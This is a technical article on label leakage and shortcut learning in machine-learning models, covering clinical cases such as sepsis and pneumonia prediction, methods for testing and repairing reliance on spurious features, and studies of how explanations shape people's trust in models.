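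Test results can reflect clinicians' opinions in the same way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. One feature was blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model treated zero as a sign of low risk, presumably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look well.

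Such traces of doctors' judgement can be very informative. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their results came close to those published for models that used the full record.

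This is a serious problem for models meant to warn doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied an early version of the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and the model estimates a patient's risk of it every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

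| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.62 in the second row uses no information from after sepsis began, so it satisfies the usual rule against using future data. But it includes warnings about patients whom doctors were already treating. Without those warnings, the model did no better than guessing. Doctors' judgement may not explain the whole drop, because ending the evaluation at the first order also changes which patients and hours are counted, as Yang and colleagues note.

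Davis and colleagues argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) that clinical models need more nuance than the common "no time machine" rule. They propose judging a feature by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and they hold that some leakage is appropriate. The sepsis model shows how each of these can matter, if the words have their ordinary meanings:

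- **Cadence** is how often the model makes a prediction. With a new score every 20 minutes, a blood test that a doctor orders at noon is future information for the 11:50 score and past information for the 12:10 score. A model that makes one prediction at admission could never use it.
- **Perspective** is the point from which the model views the case. A warning has to come from before the doctors suspect sepsis. A hospital that wants to count last year's sepsis cases is looking back, and can properly use treatments and even discharge codes.
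- **Applicability** is which patients and decisions the prediction is for. An alarm meant for patients whom nobody has begun to treat gains nothing from a feature that only treated patients have.

The rule against future information is thus too weak for the sepsis alarm and too strict for the yearly count.

### Whether the value follows from the outcome or defines the label

A value recorded before the label can still leak it if the label was calculated from that value. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, found this in two public datasets that researchers have used to build autism screening models, often with reported accuracies above 95%. Each record contains the answers to ten questions, a total score, some personal details, and a label for whether the person shows autistic traits.

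The label is not a doctor's diagnosis. In the toddler dataset, all 728 children with a score above 3 have a positive label and all 326 others have a negative one. In the second dataset, which covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults, nobody with a score below 6 has a positive label, but 1,076 people with a score of 6 or more have a negative one.

The audit therefore describes the second rule as approximate. But in its own results, models that had the score made practically no mistakes on the two datasets combined, so the rule may well be exact, with a cut-off above 6.

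| Features the models had | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Score, ten answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |

Deleting the score does not remove the leak, because the answers used to calculate it are still in the data. A model trained on those answers learns to calculate the score, which a person can do by counting.

The answers would be a legitimate feature if the label were different. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a study that trained a model on the toddler questionnaire and tested it against clinicians' diagnoses. That is a valid test, provided the clinicians did not base their diagnoses on the same questionnaire.

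Similarly, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* notes that the laboratory values that define kidney disease can be useful for automatically classifying patients who already have it. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, models without these values or close substitutes still reached an accuracy of 92.5% to 97.5%, so a high score alone does not prove that a model has such a leak.

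The way developers cut up the data can also make a feature depend on the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes sepsis datasets in which a sick patient's record stops at the onset of sepsis, while a healthy patient's runs to discharge. The time since admission then helps reveal the label, as do events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator. Each value has a correct timestamp, so an inspector would have to know how the developers built the examples to see the problem.

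### Whether the link will hold where people use the model

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that one program learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Two decades later, they trained their own model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, and it learned the same pattern.

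The pattern is real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma also passes the first three questions, because it is recorded before the prediction, describes the patient rather than the doctors' view of the current illness, and neither results from the death nor defines it.

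The danger comes from acting on the prediction. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all patients is 11%. The data contain only the 5% rate, so the model ranks asthmatic patients below average risk and therefore as safe to send home, where their risk would rise to 20%. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in that data also received intensive care.

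The same rule is correct for another purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and the prediction does not change that care.

A feature's link with the label can also fail to hold elsewhere because it comes from how the dataset was assembled. In the autism audit, the best model without questionnaire data relied mostly on age, a plausible medical predictor. But 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with about 30% of the older group, and the two groups had answered different questionnaires. Age therefore partly identified which dataset a record came from, much as the patient numbers did in the KDD Cup. Without the two age features, the AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.536. When Ben Ammar and Karamti tested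 each dataset separately with all the personal details, the AUC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. Some of the link between age and the label may be genuine, but a clinic that used only one questionnaire should not expect an AUC of 0.766.

### Rejecting a valid predictor

An inspector who has learned to be suspicious may also reject good features. Clear documented cases of experts doing this are hard to find, perhaps because teams seldom check whether a feature they deleted was sound. The closest well-measured case concerns a whole model.

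The early Epic model predicted sepsis no better than guessing before treatment, which was good reason to suspect its successor. Yang and colleagues report a test of the updated version that counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. On this evidence, an expert who dismissed the new model because of the old one would have been mostly wrong. However, doctors may have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything, so the test may not have excluded all leakage.

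An inspector could easily have discarded heart rate from the pneumonia model as a corrupt feature. Its graph looked broken, because predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast pulses but flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded values in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero for every patient with a normal pulse, 91% of the total. But the danger of a very slow or fast pulse makes medical sense, and the model would have lost that information without the feature. Chest pain and chronic lung disease both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma, but proposed to investigate before removing either feature.

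Deleting a leak lowers a model's accuracy, but so does deleting a good legitimate predictor, so the drop alone can't show whether a feature is a leak. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a US health survey to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. Removing two features, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, from roughly 0.89 to 0.84. The researchers treat both features as consequences of the heart attack.

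They are probably right for many respondents, whose doctors found the heart disease while treating the attack. But angina often comes first, and a question about whether someone has ever had it does not show which came first. Removing the question makes sense for a tool that screens people with no known heart disease. In a model that forecasts future attacks among heart patients, an earlier angina diagnosis would be a good predictor.

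### Who can answer the questions

People may not need special training to notice that something is odd. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says of the asthma rule, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." Explaining the rule took medical knowledge, and the project's doctors gave the likely reason at the next meeting.

Other leaks can be recognized only by a reader who knows what the feature names mean. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), writing from a department of epidemiology, objected to a published model of high blood pressure. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson for students, turns the case into an exercise that begins by asking what lisinopril and four other drugs are. Doctors prescribe them for high blood pressure, and a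 reader who did not know this would see only five unfamiliar names in an explanation.

| Question | Who is likely to know | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| When does the value enter the record? | Database staff | The time when the system stored it |
| Who or what produces it? | The people who order tests and enter data | Why they recorded it for some cases and not others |
| Does it follow from the outcome or define the label? | Whoever created the labels and cut up the records | A table of the feature against the label |
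| Will the link hold? | Practitioners at the place of use, and whoever will act on the predictions | What would change if people followed the model |

A doctor or a programmer working alone can get even the first question wrong. In US hospital records, staff add the "present on admission" flag to diagnoses after they have assigned the codes, so the flag doesn't prove that a diagnosis was known at the start. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to rely on the time when the record system stored each value, and to check what the timestamps mean with both clinicians and database specialists.

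Answering the third question sometimes requires no medical knowledge. Tabulating the toddlers' scores against their labels would have shown that the two matched in all 1,054 records.

Medical knowledge is not always enough either. At least two of the five researchers who puzzled over the corneal injury code have medical degrees, and they could still only guess what it meant. They could have judged it better by checking whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk, and then reading the notes of some patients who had it.

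## Confirming that the model relies on the feature, and repairing it

A model may not depend on a feature even when an inspector has good reason to call it a leak. Explanations can highlight a watermark that the model does not use, or miss a cue that it does. The direct test is to change only the feature and see whether the predictions change.

### Adding, removing and swapping the feature

Suppose heat maps suggest that a model of hand X-rays treats a hospital tag as a sign of one class. The inspector pastes the tag onto 200 untagged images that the model has put in other classes. If the model now puts 180 of them in the suspected class, the spurious score is 180/200 = 0.90. The tag also covers part of the picture, so the inspector should repeat the test with a blank patch of the same size in the same place. If the patch switches only 5 images to the suspected class, the tag itself accounts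 for nearly all of the effect, but if it switches 150, the model is mainly reacting to part of the picture being covered.

The inspector can also remove the tag from images that have it, but something has to fill the gap, and the choice of filler can change the result. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. It was right 99% of the time, but it relied on the gel under the leaf samples. Accuracy fell to 81% when the team replaced the gel with the average value of the background, and to 50%, no better than guessing, when they used the average of the whole image. Testing only the first filler would have made the problem look much smaller, though some of the extra drop with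 the second may have come from how odd those images looked.

In a table, the inspector can give each patient another patient's value for the suspected column, which keeps each value realistic. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did something similar with handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of every picture. Its shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network got 96% of the test pictures right when neither set had squares.

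These tests can catch a dependence that an explanation misses. Ross and colleagues also built a table in which each record combined 30 measurements of a tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and the species of iris revealed the diagnosis. A network trained on this table averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test records. LIME's explanation included only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

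If the predictions do not change, the inspector has learned less, because another feature may carry the same information, as "Host" can for "Posting". It is best to remove all such features together.

### Checking shortcuts in text automatically

Words are harder to remove cleanly than tags, because deleting "not" from a sentence also changes its meaning. *UNMASK* describes a program that uses language models to make the edits:

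1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It then looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. The pattern stays on the list if the inspected model gives these texts the pattern's usual label unusually often.
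4. GPT-4o rewrites some texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the answer still holds.
5. If the rewriting significantly lowers the probability that the inspected model gives to the pattern's usual label, the program counts the pattern as a verified shortcut.

The researchers tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The program kept ten of 625 candidate patterns, then verified nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Reducing the word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Removing words such as "not" and "never" from the second sentence lowered the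 probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points.

The pattern with the strongest link to its label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed the check for both models. The researchers take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example is weak support because the edits still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictory pairs, so there may have been too few examples to reach statistical significance.

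The program verified none of the 13 patterns it tested in film reviews, such as the use of "superb" or "excellent". The models may still have relied on praise, because the edits had to keep each review's meaning. A positive review would stay positive in different words, and the prediction hardly changed.

Verification can show that a model relies on a pattern, but someone still has to judge whether it should. When the models had to recognise toxic online comments, the program verified all ten patterns. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which a model should not treat as toxic in themselves. But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, and a good model should rely on insults because they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

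The edits are also imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct answer. A rewrite can change more than the pattern, and when several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all. The measured effect of any one pattern may therefore be too high.

The researchers then used the verified patterns to repair the models. For the comments, they used deep feature reweighting (DFR), retraining only BERT's last layer on a sample in which each pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless comments. When the test comments were grouped by toxicity and the identity mentioned, accuracy in the worst of the 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. DFR did not help with the sentence pairs. A different method, which trains the model alongside a simple one that is given only the shortcuts, raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4%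 to 65.0% on a test where overlapping words are misleading. On the comments, that method reached only 64.7% in the worst group.

### Deleting words and switching off learned features

The simplest repair is to delete the feature and retrain the model. LIME's developers tested whether people with no knowledge of machine learning could choose which features to delete. They started with the worse of their two newsgroup classifiers, the one trained on the original posts. Ten Mechanical Turk workers each read ten-word explanations for ten posts and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The team retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, which produced 10 classifiers. Five new workers then reviewed each of these in the same way, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250.

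A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work, not counting training. Accuracy clearly improved on the outside web pages, which the workers never saw, though the team published the gains in a graph without exact figures. The gains were larger when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. The three workers behind each final classifier deleted about 200 words between them with submodular pick, compared with 157 with random posts.

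Those workers saw at most 300 different words, so they deleted at least two thirds of them. Either most of the words in the explanations were artefacts, or the workers deleted words very freely. Comparing them with workers who deleted words without seeing explanations would have helped show how much of the improvement came from LIME.

Deleting words is less practical for a neural network that combines them into features of its own. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people switch off these learned features instead. Their networks turned each text into 30 numbers, each of which responded to certain short phrases. For every number, the program drew a word cloud of the phrases that raised it most. Ten workers said which class the cloud fitted, if any. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the network used the feature for, the program disabled it:

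*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

- *f* is the list of 30 learned features, and *W* and *b* are the weights and constants of the last layer.
- *Q* is a table of ones and zeros. A column of zeros disables one feature.
- ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, *p*.

The program then retrained the last layer with the remaining features.

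On the atheism and Christianity posts, the workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Many of the phrases for atheism were names of people who posted in the newsgroup. The F-score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from outside the newsgroups.

The same procedure made other networks more biased. The team had trained them to recognise abusive messages, using data in which messages about women were too often labelled abusive. The instructions told workers not to treat gender as evidence for either class, but the workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender, 18 out of 30 on average. This reduced most measures of bias, but the F-score fell by 4% on that dataset.

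A learned feature can thus mix a bad cue with a good one, and a person can only keep both or disable both. Even features that look useless may help the model. In a test on product reviews, disabling the ten features that workers had rated lowest slightly reduced the F-score. The method also takes more work for larger networks. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and each would need at least one word cloud and several votes.

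Deleting a feature also leaves any proxies in the data, such as the image measurements in the KDD Cup. The inspector can check for proxies as the winning team did, by testing whether the remaining features predict the deleted one.

### Penalising reliance during training

Ross and colleagues leave the feature in the data and make it costly for the model to use. Someone marks the parts of each training example that should not matter. Training then minimises

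*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [ *A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ (Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ) ]² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

- *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- *x*ₙⱼ is the value of feature *j* in example *n*.
- *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if somebody has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example, and 0 otherwise.
- *θ*ᵢ are the model's parameters.
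- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The first sum rewards right answers, as in ordinary training, and the last discourages large parameters. The middle sum is new, and it grows when a small change in a marked feature would change the model's probabilities.

A simple two-class model might multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability. If the hospital tag has a weight of 2 and the model gives one class a probability of 0.9, the derivative in the middle sum is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. If training reduces the tag's weight to 0.2 and other features keep the probability at 0.9, the square falls to 0.0256, a hundredth of what it was. The model can make this change without losing accuracy only if the other features are good enough to replace the tag.

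On both the digits with grey squares and the tumour records with flower measurements, the penalty restored the accuracy the network had when there was no false cue to learn. People may not need to mark every example. In a smaller test with coloured pixels, marking about 5% of the training examples was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, and 50 examples were enough if the program included them in every training step.

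Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two sums are about equally large. In their test, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far higher one made the model no more accurate than random guessing. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation score fails here because the validation data contain the same false cue.

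When nobody knows which features to mark, the program can search for alternative models automatically. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest derivatives, and trains another model that has to avoid them. An expert then chooses among the models. One extra round was enough to produce a model that did not rely on the grey squares, although later models sometimes relied on them again.

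The penalty uses derivatives, so it has the same weakness as gradient heat maps. A network can depend on a fully visible tag and still have a small penalty.

### Correcting explanations one at a time

Schramowski and colleagues collect such corrections interactively, in a method they call explanatory interactive learning. The program picks an example and shows a person the model's prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program then retrains the model and picks another example.

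There are two ways to use the marks. One is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which Schramowski's team applied to a late layer of the network. The other is to add copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but random values in the marked part, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The second method works with any kind of model.

The team tested both methods on small pictures of clothing with a false cue in the training set. The uncorrected network was right on 48% of the test pictures. One altered copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and three copies or the penalty raised it to 85%. But a program took the place of the person in this test, and it marked every false cue and nothing else. The experiments with word clouds suggest that real people would do worse.

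For the beet leaves, the penalty raised accuracy from 50% to 82% with the harsher filler and from 81% to 87% with the milder one. Accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the team could not fully remove the network's reliance on the background.

They also trained a network on some of the photographs in which a copyright tag identifies the horses. After they corrected the network, the heat map no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Neither result is good evidence of whether the repair worked. The correction trains the network to produce a different heat map, so we would expect a clean one even if the network still relied partly on the tag. The fall in accuracy could mean that the network had stopped using the tag, or that it had also stopped using something useful. Pasting the tag onto pictures of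 cars again would have been a better test.

### When the repair creates a leak

Medical researchers often want to keep a feature but remove the influence of a confounder, a third factor linked to both the feature and the label. They usually predict each feature from the confounder with a straight-line formula and keep only the difference between the real and predicted values. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this method can add information to the features instead of removing it.

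Suppose the confounder is depression, and one feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 0. The average answer is 0.50 among people with depression and 0.52 among everyone else. The adjustment subtracts each group's average:

| | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Without depression | −0.52 | 0.48 |

The original answer revealed almost nothing about depression, but the adjusted answer reveals it exactly because all four values are different. A linear model can make little use of such small gaps, but a decision tree can split the data between 0.48 and 0.50. If depression is linked to the label, the tree's accuracy will rise.

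Hamdan and colleagues found a real case in a dataset of speech recordings from 126 people, half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest that predicted ADHD from the speech features had an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rose to 0.86 after the team adjusted the features for age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they adjusted for the depression score alone.

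To find out why, they shuffled each speech feature among the participants before adjusting for depression. Shuffled features contain no information about who has ADHD, but the AUC was still 0.84, so most of the performance must have come from the adjustment. These features were continuous, so the forest could not have used the four-value trick in the table. The adjustment had apparently shifted unevenly distributed features in a way that revealed the depression score.

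An inspector can run the same check with little effort. One of the team's own simulations showed that it misses some cases, so a normal result after shuffling doesn't prove that the adjustment is safe. A higher score after adjustment is a reason to look further. The adjustment may have uncovered a real signal that the confounder had hidden, but the possibility of a leak deserves at least as much concern.

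### How current repairs compare

Most repairs come with a test by their inventors, on data of their choice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of them on the same image models. One was DFR. The others were:

- Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the groups of images on which the model does worst.
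- P-ClArC, which finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the false cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to marked pixels.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

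The researchers deliberately made the task hard by including few images that broke the link between the label and the false cue. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 for validation. In the "symmetric" versions below, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, it matched in 98% of one class and was evenly split in the other. The scores are percentage accuracies averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

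| Task (false cue) | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital), symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
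| Cancer in tissue (hospital), asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine cases that Delzer and Bender tested, including three not shown here. But its teacher was another network, trained on balanced data without the false correlation, and anyone with enough balanced data to train that network could use it instead of repairing the original model. A human expert could be the teacher, but checking four altered versions of every image would be a lot of work, and the expert might make mistakes that the network did not.

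The other four methods had an advantage too, because the researchers gave them labels showing which images contained the cue. In practice, somebody has to produce those labels. The team tried to do so by grouping heat maps with SpRAy, but got no usable labels in four of the nine cases. In the other five, they mostly had to draw the groups by hand. With the SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC reached 68.8% on the follicles, which is worse than no repair.

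Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable. In most datasets, the rarest combinations of class and cue had two validation images each. Misclassifying one of those images lowers the accuracy for that combination by 50 percentage points and the average over all four combinations by 12.5, which is more than many of the differences in the table. The team also trained only one starting model per dataset, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

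### Testing the repaired model on data without the artefact

Before any repair, the symmetric tissue model classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but 55.3% of the test images, in which the hospital no longer predicted cancer. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have seen nothing to repair, and would probably have rejected a good repair because it lowered that accuracy.

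The inspector therefore needs a new test in which the artefact cannot help the model. The quickest way to make one is to randomise the artefact in existing data, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares, or to choose cases so that the artefact is equally common in every class. This covers only the artefact the inspector knows about. For example, a test with random hospital tags will not reveal that a model has switched from the tag to the contrast of the hospital's scanner.

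Data from another place or time can reveal such a switch, provided the new source doesn't share the artefact. A third hospital that also sends its sickest patients to one scanner would be a poor choice. The inspector should test the original and repaired models on the same new cases, and paste or swap the suspected feature again to see whether the spurious score has fallen. If the team tries several repairs and keeps the one that does best on the new data, its score on those data will be somewhat too high, so the final check needs cases that weren't used to choose the repair.

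## How explanations change people's trust

Testing a model on new data takes time, and people form an opinion of it long before they see the results. Explanations can raise or lower that opinion, sometimes when they should do the opposite.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers usually measure stated trust with rating scales. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that critics consider these scales unreliable and easy to misread. Their study measured reliance instead, by letting people choose between a model's estimate and their own. Reliance is closer to what matters in practice, but it can also be ambiguous, since people may accept a model's answer because they had already reached it themselves.

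Neither measure alone shows whether the trust is warranted. To check this, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people trust objectively better models more than worse ones. In an experiment with only one model, researchers can still compare how people treat its right and wrong predictions.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that how much people say they trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone.

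In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were slightly more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing how it worked. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who could not.

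Too much information may have caused this. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout removed nearly all of the difference. In another, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. It may therefore help an inspector to look at the case before the explanation.

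### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how much people relied on a model and how this affected accuracy. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as people working alone, and was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set. Some participants saw only the model's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was often words highlighted by LIME.

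On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% of the time when LIME also highlighted the words supporting the answer. Both figures are higher than the model's 84%, but the explanations didn't improve people's overall accuracy. They made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with the admission test, which used human-written explanations.

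Overall accuracy can hide this loss because a fairly good model makes few mistakes. Suppose explanations raise people's acceptance of right answers from 94% to 96% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. Over 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, people gain 0.84 correct decisions and lose 0.80. Their accuracy barely changes, but the number of mistakes they accept rises by a quarter. Leaks make the loss even harder to see, because a model with a strong leak makes hardly any mistakes on cases from its own dataset.

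The exception was the book reviews, where people did about 5% better with explanations than with confidence alone when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model made most of its mistakes there on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The kind of explanation matters too. In Röber and colleagues' experiment, 236 people estimated house prices. Only one kind of explanation made them choose the model's estimate more often than no explanation did. It showed ranges of feature values that would have changed the prediction. Scores for the importance of each feature did not have this effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying more on the model was probably useful here. But the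 experiment did not compare models, and people might have relied more on a bad one as well.

### Understanding an unfair model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Zhanna Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied how much people said they trusted a model that they had good reason to reject. The model predicted income from age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and recommended who should get a loan based on that prediction. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

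The researchers recruited 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw seven examples, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions. Participants answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

The first six groups saw displays from five existing tools: LIME; SHAP, which supplied two displays; ELI5, which lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table; Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which graph how the prediction would change if one feature changed; and Anchors, which gives if-then rules.

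| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays that people understood least produced the highest trust. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for about 8% of the variation in trust.

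Perceived bias seems to explain the link between comprehension and lower trust. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Apart from this link through perceived bias, comprehension had no detectable effect on trust. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the model might have been quicker to call it biased.

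Three more experiments tested cause and effect by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit numbers to the Ceteris-Paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
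| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a more complicated display for the biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second row is the best evidence of warranted trust. With the same display, people trusted the fairer model more even though it was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%). In the third row, trust rose although the model had not changed. One group could see extra graphs by hovering over a feature, while the other saw a simpler version without axes. The rise was nearly half as large as the one from making the model fairer.

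The first and third experiments used only the biased model, so they do not show whether a clearer display helps people tell fair models from unfair ones. A display that made every model look discriminatory would also have lowered trust in this one. That could have happened here, since some participants called the fairer model discriminatory just because its features included sex and age.

Participants' own interests may have affected their trust more than any of these changes did. They trusted the model much more when they thought it would lend to them, or would be right to refuse them (*d* = 1.26). An inspector who stands to gain from a model's decisions may therefore be poorly placed to judge whether it can be trusted.

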